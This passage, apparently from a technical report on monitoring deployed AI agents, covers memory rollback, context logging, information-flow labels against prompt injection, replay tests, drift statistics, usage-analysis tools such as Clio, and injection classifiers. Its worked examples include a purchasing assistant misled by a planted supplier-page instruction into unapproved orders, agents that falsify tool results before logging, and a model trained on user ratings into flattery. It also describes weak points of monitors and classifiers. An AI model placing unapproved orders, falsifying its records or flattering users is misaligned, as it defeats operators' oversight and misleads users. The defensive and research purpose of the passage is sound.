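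A source label can record who supplied a memory, when, and whether anyone confirmed it. The toner note would have been less misleading with a link to the March conversation, where the manager explained the exception. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a system that keeps each lesson linked to the evidence behind it, so the agent can check whether the lesson fits a new situation. It also counts the tasks that memory makes worse separately from those it helps to solve, because an average can hide the losses. Labels are most useful against text from strangers and give less protection when a trusted user is wrong.

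User review has a similar limit, because a user who still believes a misconception will probably approve a memory note that contains it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* proposes showing users their profile and indicating which details influenced each reply, but it did not test the idea. Sycophancy fell sharply after users admitted a mistake, which suggests that corrections can work once they reach the memory.

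Rollback means restoring the memory to an earlier state. Deleting one faulty rule may not be enough, as Wang and colleagues explain, because the agent has already acted on it and saved records of those actions:

faulty rule → actions that follow it → saved records → the same rule again

The agent can infer the rule again from the records even if the original rule is gone. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later faulty rules that fit this account, but these don't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

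To support their analysis, they attached to each record a list of the stored rules that were in the agent's context when the record was made, and kept the list even after a rule on it was deleted. An operator could use such lists to find every record made while a faulty rule was in context. Some of those records will be sound, because an agent can read a rule without following it. Restoring a complete copy of the memory from before March would make it unnecessary to separate sound records from bad ones, but would also erase everything useful the assistant had learned since. Neither method removes the unapproved toner orders from the company's own records, where they could still serve as precedents.

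## Recording inputs and finding which one caused a behaviour

If a purchasing assistant orders £570 of toner in June without asking first, the cause may be a note from March, a sentence on the supplier's page, a summary that left out the rule about asking first, or chance. To find out which, the operator needs a record of what the model read, a way to trace each part to its source, and a test of whether that part changed the assistant's behaviour.

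### What a useful record contains

The most important item to record is the exact context c_t at each model call. A transcript of the visible conversation is not enough, because the harness may have added or removed text, as the bug in Claude Code did.

| Item to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact context at each model call | Whether the spending rule was in view when the model acted |
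| Source and time of each part | Whether the price was out of date |
| Versions and settings of the model and harness | Whether an update changed the behaviour while the inputs stayed the same |
| History before and after each compaction | Whether the summary lost or altered an instruction |
| Memory reads and writes | Which earlier session a note came from |
| Tool calls and results, including errors | What the assistant did, and what it had read before doing it |

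Storing every context in full is wasteful, because each one repeats most of the one before. If each of n calls adds k tokens, the full contexts come to

k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2

If an operator stores the full context at every call, a run of 200 calls that each add 1,000 tokens would take up 20.1 million tokens, compared with 200,000 for the new text alone. The operator can instead store each piece of text once and keep an ordered list of the pieces in each context. It can also store a hash of each context, a short code computed from the text that almost certainly changes if the text does, so that investigators can check that they have rebuilt the context correctly.

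Hashes can also reveal tampering. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, altering an old entry breaks the chain. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on agent records and found little reporting of such protection. But a chain only protects entries already in the log. If an agent falsifies a tool result before it is logged, as some did in the OpenAI incident, the false entry will still pass the hash check.

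### Traces and spans

Engineers often record the work of a large software system as traces. A trace is a tree of spans that covers one task. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a search, with its start time, end time and a set of named values. All the spans in a trace share an identifier. In the trace of the toner order, the top span covers the agent's whole run, and the spans below it cover the first model call, the catalogue search, the second model call and the order.

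OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for such records, formed a group in April 2024 to agree on common names for generative AI operations, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, still had the status "Development", and had no official release there by 21 August. An operator who compares logs over several months therefore needs to know which version each log follows.

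OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, published before the move, separates routine information from content that an operator must choose to record:

| Operation | Routine information | Recorded only by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model requested, model that answered, token counts, reason the output ended | System instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
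| Tool call | Tool name, call identifier, type of error | Arguments and result |
| Retrieval of documents | Data source, type of error | Search query, documents found |

By default, a trace of the toner order would show that the assistant searched the catalogue and how many tokens it read. It would not include the £95 price, the note from March or the spending rule. It can help explain why a run was slow or expensive, but rarely why the assistant placed the wrong order.

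OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out content by default because it is often large and sensitive. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the span. The conventions also allow operators to shorten messages, but investigators can't faithfully replay a run from shortened inputs.

A trace can also break where one system calls another. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Greptime explains that the agent and the tool's server produce two unconnected traces unless they pass an identifier between them. If the supplier runs the catalogue, the operator may see only the result, not how the supplier's system produced it.

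### What practitioners find missing

Rao and colleagues include broken traces among the problems they describe in their NIST report, AI 800-4. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with government staff, companies and academic researchers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring and a list of problems, and the team sorted extracts from the papers in the same way. The workshop attendance figures add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250. The organisers worked from notes rather than recordings. The report describes what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how often each problem occurs.

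Participants had trouble with logging when a system's parts ran in different places. When a system has many agents, communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of all of them at the same moment. No single organisation has all the information, because developers, hosts and application providers each hold part of it. Employees may also use AI services through personal accounts, which leave no record at the company.

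Rao and colleagues also report that there is too little research on feedback loops between people and AI systems, which one participant described as something "we're not thinking about enough". They use the term broadly, to include customer feedback that developers use for training. Participants also asked how to document changes in users' own behaviour. If employees learn that the assistant approves orders more readily when they call them urgent, the log will contain more requests described as urgent, but it won't show that the assistant's earlier replies taught employees to use the word.

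Fuller records would help with some of these problems but would reduce privacy. A complete log contains everything users told the system, including confidential documents and, in some services, conversations resembling therapy. Removing names may not be enough to make a log anonymous, since the times and details of an agent's activity can still identify the person it worked for. Companies may also need consent to share logs legally, or may have promised business customers not to share them.

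Deleting content sooner reduces the risk but destroys evidence. If the operator deletes full conversations after 60 days, the March exchange in which the manager explained the exception will be gone by the June order. Summaries of usage across many conversations expose less about each person, but nobody can replay a run from them. One compromise is to keep the content for a limited time under strict access rules and keep the hashes, versions and sources for longer.

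### Labels that follow the data

A trace shows the order of events, but not necessarily which inputs could have affected an action. Information-flow control, an established technique in computer security, labels each input and carries the label over to anything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to language-model agents in a system called FIDES.

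FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label states who may read it. For a result derived from inputs x_1 to x_n, the label is

ℓ(result) = ℓ(x_1) ⊔ ℓ(x_2) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(x_n)

The symbol ⊔ means the least restrictive label that respects all the inputs' restrictions. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted. If the confidentiality labels are lists of permitted readers, only people on every list may read the result. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent reads one email that Alex and Priya may see and another that Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may see a reply based on both, so the agent can't on its own send it to Marco.

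Before the agent carries out a tool call, a separate program compares the labels with a policy and allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. The check doesn't depend on the model detecting a problem.

Suppose the purchasing assistant's policy forbids orders from an untrusted context without human approval.

| What enters the context | Label of the new item | Label of the whole context |
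|---|---|---|
| System prompt with the £500 rule | Trusted | Trusted |
| Employee's request for toner | Trusted | Trusted |
| Supplier's catalogue page | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Assistant's reasoning and proposed order | Untrusted, because it draws on the page | Untrusted |

If the page contains the planted sentence about trade customers, the policy stops the order even if the model treats that sentence as true. But it also stops an ordinary £480 order based on a page with no planted text, so the assistant could never place an order by itself after looking up a price.

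FIDES can avoid this by keeping the page out of the main model's context. The harness stores the page in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name. A second, quarantined model reads the page but can't call any tools, and the harness can restrict its answer to a fixed form that the planted sentence doesn't fit, such as a number. The operator can then allow orders based on such a number, and an ordinary program can multiply the price by six and compare the total with £500. CaMeL, another system from 2025, also separates the two roles, but its main model writes a program that sets out the steps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that both systems build on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models.

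If the page gave a false price of £80, the assistant would still order without asking, because a false price is also a number. The labels limit what an untrusted page can make the assistant do, but they don't check whether what the page says is true.

### Results and costs of labelling

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines everyday tool tasks with prompt injection attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Without policy checks, some practical attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding data was not enough by itself.

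With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Both models are now old. The advantage comes from hiding untrusted data, which leaves the agent free to take more actions. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent, which shows roughly how much the extra machinery reduces task completion.

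*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with a newer system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace messaging service Slack. With policies enforced, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL across nearly all the models tested, and about 15% more without them. ELBA lets a sub-agent that has read untrusted data keep using tools as long as the labels permit each call. The comparison comes from ELBA's developers and covers one group of tasks, but it suggests that the way a system uses labels greatly affects how many tasks it can still complete.

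The protection also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages, system prompts and tool descriptions are trustworthy, although a tool's description can change after approval. In Microsoft's work with GitHub, files from private repositories count as trusted. If an employee copies hostile text from a website into a private file, the system wrongly labels that text as trusted.

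Some information also travels without a label. If a program changes a public setting only when a secret value is "yes", anyone who sees the setting unchanged can infer that the value is "no". *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that CaMeL doesn't label a change that never runs, and that the formal guarantee for FIDES covers only one kind of agent loop, not every program an agent might write.

In long runs, the main difficulty is that labels accumulate. If each tool result is untrusted with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the context is still trusted after n results is

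(1 − q)^n

If one result in ten is untrusted, the chance that a context contains only trusted results falls to about 12% after 20 results. A summary of an untrusted context is also untrusted, as is any note the agent saves from it. When a later session loads that note, its context becomes untrusted before anyone types anything. Eventually almost everything is labelled untrusted, and the label no longer distinguishes one input from another.

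*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses graded labels, which estimate how much information from each input reaches an output. These estimates would preserve more detail but could be wrong, so a policy based on them would be less certain to stop an attack. The operator could also accept digitally signed documents from known sources or ask a person to approve doubtful actions, but Microsoft warns that frequent approval requests make people less vigilant. Microsoft's support for labels in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, is experimental and doesn't yet cover all tools.

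Labels show an investigator which inputs could have influenced the toner order, but not which ones did. Wang and colleagues' survey also distinguishes influence from evidence. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a correct price can justify an action even if the agent took it because of something else.

### Replaying a run without one input

To find out whether an input made a difference, an investigator can run the model again from the recorded context, with and without that input:

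effect = P(action | context) − P(action | context without the input)

Several experiments described earlier used this method. For instance, Chen put a missing rule back into a summary and the violations stopped.

Because the model's output varies by chance, each version needs many runs. Suppose the assistant orders without approval in 30% of runs with the March note and 10% without it. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

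n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2))]² / (p_1 − p_2)²

Here p_1 = 0.3, p_2 = 0.1, and p̄ is their average, 0.2. The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. The figure 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Then

n = [1.96 × 0.566 + 0.84 × 0.548]² / 0.2² ≈ 62

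The investigator therefore needs about 124 runs in total. Even then, the size of the effect is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Distinguishing a 30% rate from a 25% rate would take about 1,250 runs of each version. DriftGuard's three repetitions are enough to detect only large effects.

Testing every input soon requires many runs. With 40 inputs, 62 runs without each one and 62 with the full context come to 2,542. Even if none of the inputs mattered, about two would appear to matter at the 5% level. The investigator can first use labels and traces to shorten the list, then remove inputs in groups, divide any group that has an effect, and confirm the result with new runs.

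Removing text also shortens the context, which can change a model's performance, so replacing it with neutral text of the same length is often a better comparison. The content of a deleted input may also remain elsewhere in the context, for example if the assistant read the note and then wrote "orders up to £600 are fine" in its reasoning. The investigator then has to remove everything derived from the note, or restart the run from just before the assistant read it. Provenance labels help to find the derived passages.

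An input can have a large effect without being faulty. The assistant would order nothing without the employee's request, but nothing was wrong with that request. It is more useful to replace a suspect input with what should have been there, such as a note that includes the reason for the exception, and compare the results than to simply remove the input.

### When replay misleads

If either of two inputs is enough to cause the action, removing one at a time can clear both. Suppose the June context contained both the faulty note and a supplier's page with the planted sentence, and replay gave these invented results:

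| Inputs left in the context | Orders without approval |
|---|---|
| Note and planted sentence | 90% |
| Note only | 90% |
| Planted sentence only | 90% |
| Neither | 5% |

Removing only the note or only the sentence has no effect, but removing both lowers the rate by 85 percentage points. An investigator who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among several contributors, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. The note raises the rate by 85 points if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its share is 42.5 points, and the sentence gets the same. The method needs results for every combination of inputs, and ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, so investigators with many inputs to check have to test a sample of the combinations.

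The opposite problem arises when the action needs both inputs. Removing either one then prevents the action, so each appears responsible for the full 85 points and the two effects add up to more than the total.

Replay can also fail because the world has changed. Suppose that in June the assistant ordered £570 of toner without approval in 90% of runs with the note and 5% without it. When the investigator repeats the test in July with a live catalogue, the unit price has fallen to £80 and the same order costs £480. The assistant now correctly places the order without asking, with or without the note. The measured effect is zero, even though the note caused the June order.

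Using the recorded tool results solves this problem until the agent does something new. If the assistant searches for a different supplier during the replay, the log has no result for that search. The investigator can stop there and compare only the first action that differs, or continue with a simulated supplier, whose answers may be unrealistic. In either case, the investigator must replace the real tools with stand-ins so that the test doesn't order more toner.

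The model may have changed too. A provider can withdraw the old version or alter its settings, and the operator may have the earlier reasoning only in encrypted form. If the recorded context no longer produces the original behaviour at close to the old rate, the operator can learn little about the original run by removing inputs from that context.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Some operators will have a legal duty to keep records. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and credit decisions. An assistant that orders office supplies would probably not count as high-risk.

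| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, usually the developer | Build the system so that it can record relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 15 | Provider | Address feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale, and protect systems against manipulation |
| 26 | Deployer, the organisation that uses the system | Monitor its operation, report risks and serious incidents, and normally keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
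| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies what the logs must contain only for certain remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the input that produced a match. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't expressly require a record of the exact context at each model call. A provider might therefore argue that a log of events without their content is enough, although such a log would often be useless for replay. Data protection law can override the six-month minimum for keeping logs in Article 26.

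These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law regulates.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act has a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The rule applies to systems that "continue to learn" after sale, but the Act doesn't define that phrase, and it is unsettled whether it covers a model with fixed weights and a memory. In machine learning, "learning" usually means changing a model's weights, and in that sense an assistant that only saves notes doesn't learn. But the Act regulates whole systems, and memory is part of the system. If a recruitment assistant saves its biased assessment of one candidate and reads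 it when assessing the next, it creates the kind of loop the rule describes.

The answer would also affect when a provider must have a system reassessed. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them in the first one. A provider that denies that its system learns may find it harder to rely on this exception when memory changes the system's behaviour.

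Even under the narrow reading, Article 15 requires protection against inputs designed to make a model err. That could cover a memory planted by an attacker, but not an honest user's mistake that the system stores and repeats.

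## Watching the whole stream of inputs for change

Replay can explain one toner order. An operator whose assistant handles 100,000 conversations a week also needs to know whether users have begun to ask for different things, and nobody can read enough of the logs to find out. Operators usually choose a reference period, such as the weeks in which they tested the system, and compare each new week's inputs with the inputs from that period. This is difficult, and Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the challenges of monitoring.

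### New inputs or new responses

Let x be what a user sends and y the response. The probability of a particular input together with a particular response is

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y | x) is the distribution of responses to a given input. P(x) changes when employees ask more about pensions and less about toner. If the assistant starts answering the same pension question differently, only P(y | x) changes.

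The letter y can also stand for the right response instead of the actual one. When a government raises the pension age, employees may keep asking the same question in the same words, but last year's answer is now wrong. Statisticians call this change in the right response to the same input concept drift. The assistant may start giving wrong answers even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

A test that compares inputs alone can detect only a change in their distribution, P(x), so it would have missed the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code.

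A system's outputs can change just because the mix of requests has changed, so comparing outputs alone doesn't show whether the system itself has changed. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 30% of emotional conversations and 5% of all others. If emotional conversations rise from 10% to 20% of all conversations, the overall flattery rate rises from 7.5% to 10%, even though the chatbot behaves as before in each kind of conversation. The operator can separate the two effects by comparing rates within each category, or by sending the system the same few hundred messages every week. If the answers to those fixed messages change by more than chance would explain, the cause is the model or its harness. To find out whether the right answers have changed, somebody has to keep the answer key up to date.

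### The population stability index

Lenders have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current loan applicants resemble those on whom they built a credit model. To apply it to a chatbot, the operator sorts conversations into categories and calculates

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) · ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the share of category i in the reference period and q_i is its share now. A category adds zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount if it has. By convention, a total below 0.1 counts as little change and a total above 0.25 as a large change.

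| Category | Reference period | This week | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 50% | 0.0182 |
| Writing | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Emotional talk | 10% | 20% | 0.0693 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0875 |

The index is about 0.088, so a monitor set to the usual threshold of 0.1 doesn't raise an alarm. But emotional talk has doubled, and Lu and colleagues saw models drift from their usual manner in such conversations. The index measures only how much the mix has changed, regardless of how much the change matters. An operator who knows that one category carries more risk can give it a separate alarm.

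The customary levels also take no account of sample size. If nothing has really changed, chance alone produces an average index of roughly

(K − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

for K categories and samples of n and m conversations. With three categories and 1,000 conversations in each period, this is 0.004, so chance can hardly explain a value of 0.088. With 100 categories it is about 0.2, and the 0.1 alarm would go off practically every week.

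The choice of reference period can hide a change. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How People Use ChatGPT* that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of consumer use in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. With June 2024 as the reference, the index for that change is about 0.17. But if the share rose evenly through the year, comparing each month with the one before would have given only about 0.001 each time. A monitor needs a fixed reference to detect slow change and a recent one to detect sudden change.

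### Comparing texts without categories

The index can't detect a change within a category. Coding might stay at 50% of conversations while users move from school exercises to attacks on websites. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids categories by comparing the messages' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)]

Here x and x′ are messages drawn at random from the reference period, z and z′ are messages from this week, E is an average over many such pairs, and k measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is

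k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The setting σ determines how quickly it falls.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between two old messages, 0.58 between two new ones, and 0.55 between an old one and a new one. Then MMD² = 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08. If old and new messages came from the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and the result would be zero. To judge whether 0.08 could be due to chance, the operator mixes the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates MMD², repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 0.08 or more, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

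A significant result doesn't show what has changed, so someone still has to read the messages that least resemble the old ones. The result also depends on the embedding model. Replacing that model partway through would create an apparent change, and some models place "order it" and "don't order it" close together, which could hide a real change.

A small group of new messages barely raises MMD². If a new kind of message replaces a share ε of the old traffic, MMD² is ε² times what it would be if the new kind had replaced all of it. If the new kind makes up 1% of messages, MMD² is therefore one ten-thousandth of that full value.

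### False alarms

Usage varies with the calendar. Student use drops in July and recovers in September, and office workers send fewer messages at weekends. Chatterji and colleagues report seven-day averages to smooth out the weekly pattern. Comparing a week with the same week a year earlier accounts for seasonal changes, but the users may no longer be the same people. ChatGPT's daily messages on consumer plans grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion over the year that Chatterji and colleagues measured.

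Running many tests also produces false alarms. An operator who watches 20 topics in five languages runs 100 tests a week. At the 5% level, about five of them will raise an alarm in a week when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. The operator can divide the 5% by the number of tests and run each at the 0.05% level, which lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5% but makes smaller real changes harder to detect.

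A less obvious cause is that messages from one conversation resemble each other. Most tests assume independent observations, but someone who asks about a divorce will probably send another ten messages about it. For n messages from conversations of t turns each, with a correlation ρ between messages in the same conversation, the sample is worth only

n / (1 + (t − 1)ρ)

independent messages. With 10,000 messages, ten turns per conversation and ρ = 0.5, that is about 1,800. A test that treats all 10,000 as independent would then raise a false alarm about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Sampling one message from each conversation removes this problem, though one person may still account for many conversations. The operator can also limit how many messages it takes from each user.

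### Clio

Anthropic built Clio to study its users' conversations without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants. Ordinary software counts things like the number of turns.
2. An embedding model converts the answers into vectors, and a standard algorithm, k-means, groups similar ones into clusters.
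3. A model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. A model arranges the clusters into broader groups, which analysts explore on a map. They can also see how a cluster has changed over time.

Clio doesn't require anyone to choose the categories beforehand, so it can reveal uses that nobody expected. It is also cheap, costing about $49 per 100,000 conversations by Tamkin and colleagues' estimate.

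To protect privacy, Clio instructs the models that summarise conversations and describe clusters to omit private information. It also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains private details. An audit of a run on 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final clusters, but these measures give no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

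To check accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a similar set about harmful subjects, perhaps partly because Claude was evasive when it wrote the test conversations. Human reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. These conversations matter most for detecting drift, because a user may move from a routine task to a sensitive subject.

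Clusters can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found that the accounts were working together, and removed them. Safety runs like this one omit the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it detects only patterns across many conversations.

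Clio also helps to check other monitors. When a model rated a cluster as harmless but Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged it, the classifiers were probably raising false alarms. Such clusters included advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

### Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and given outside researchers indirect access to it. In 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, and received only clusters and counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that staff read every cluster description before releasing it, and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study.

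Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published clusters. They identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and found its protections insufficient. They dispute that the Imperial audit settles the question. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which should improve privacy but will also hide more small groups.

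The pilot exposed problems with measurement too. According to Anthropic, a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and the error is hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on conversations with Claude, whose users do less casual and creative writing.

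If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none. Cluster descriptions also tend to exaggerate, and may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". The instructions that produce the descriptions favour clear statements of harm, which helps analysts find real problems but makes the clusters a poor measure of how common those problems are.

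Comparisons over time are also difficult because two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. A cluster's apparent growth from 2% to 3% between two weeks may only reflect how the algorithm divided the data. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to show what each category contains. It also warns that the published accuracy figures apply to topics, not to judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. Anyone using the tool to look for growing sycophancy or distress would have to validate those judgements separately.

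### OpenAI's usage research

OpenAI's researchers chose fixed categories. For their main analysis, Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and took one message from each. A program called Privacy Filter removed personal details, and language models then sorted the messages by topic, by purpose and by whether they concerned work. The researchers saw only the categories. They checked the instructions for the sorting models against public conversations. The United Nations University reports that in a separate analysis, which linked usage to jobs and education, queries returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

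Fixed categories let analysts compare one month with another. Chatterji and colleagues, for instance, used them to show that the share of work messages fell mainly because existing users changed their habits, not because new users arrived. The drawback is that a new kind of use is counted under whichever old category fits it best, which hides it.

The sample also excludes business accounts, closed or banned accounts, deleted conversations, and users who said they were under 18, opted out of training, or weren't logged in. It would therefore miss a distressed 16-year-old who gave their true age, or a spammer OpenAI had already banned. Taking one message per conversation avoids the problem of dependent turns but can't show how a conversation developed, although the sorting models do receive some of the preceding messages.

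Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. An earlier study of online posts had ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, but Chatterji and colleagues think its sources were unrepresentative. At June 2025 volume, 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day. If that share doubled and the other topics shrank in proportion, the population stability index would be only about 0.014.

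OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series with messages up to September 2026. It excludes enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI says it probably understates business and technical use. It therefore largely omits the agents that read the most tool results and run the longest.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Users also rate answers directly with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings can reveal bad answers that no automatic test covers. But they measure whether the user liked the answer, which isn't the same as whether it was right or good for them, so a chatbot's ratings may improve if it becomes more flattering.

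OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the earlier example of a training loop, used user ratings as a reward signal. The new weights produced a different distribution of replies to the same user message, so P(y | x) changed, while P(x) need not have. Comparing users' messages before and after the release would not have revealed the change.

A simple formula shows how a reward for good ratings can weaken an existing safeguard:

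total reward = r_main + w · r_ratings

In a hypothetical example, flattering a user loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 2 points in ratings. Training then favours flattery whenever the weight w is greater than 0.5, even though the main signal still penalises it. The real case was more complicated because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the episode to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

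According to OpenAI's fuller account, tests on prepared questions generally looked good before the update's release. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with other users', the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process.

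The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn good ratings is likely to do well in a test that counts them, whether it earns them by being helpful or by flattering people. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than the experts' doubts, which were vague but were the only evidence of a problem that didn't depend on users' approval.

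The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. User feedback had contributed to the fault and also helped expose it, but OpenAI doesn't say which signals were decisive.

It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. Sending the old and new models a fixed set of messages in which users describe a bad plan or a false belief would directly measure how the replies changed, regardless of whether users liked them.

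## Screening single inputs and whole runs

Weekly statistics can show that employees have begun to ask about pensions, but they won't reveal a single supplier page that contains an instruction for the purchasing assistant to skip approval. A monitor has to judge each input separately to catch that page, and it has to follow the whole run, from the user's request to the agent's last action, to catch harm that builds up over several steps.

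Most of these monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Attackers who adapt to a monitor lower its detection rate, so published rates are best read as upper limits.

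### Classifiers that read each tool result

Developers usually screen for planted instructions with a classifier, a small language model trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text. The harness sends each tool result to the classifier before the agent reads it. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, and the harness acts on any result that scores above a set threshold.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen of these classifiers on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, the latter of which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu first ran the tool calls that solve each task, without a model or an attacker, so every result was certain to be harmless. Liu then placed attacks in the data, repeated the same calls, and counted a result as containing an attack if it differed from the clean version. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied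 emails, tables and code with inserted attacks.

For six of the classifiers, the table gives the false alarm rate at the classifier's default threshold and the detection rate at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs.

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | Detection on AgentDojo | Detection on τ-bench | Detection on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
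| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a message saying only that a password had been updated. If the harness drops flagged results, the agent can't finish that task. Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a run. An AgentDojo task produces about 3.5 results. If ProtectAI v2's false alarms were independent, about 71% of tasks would have at least one, close to the measured 69.1%. Under the same assumption, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise at least one alarm in about 40% of harmless runs with 50 results.

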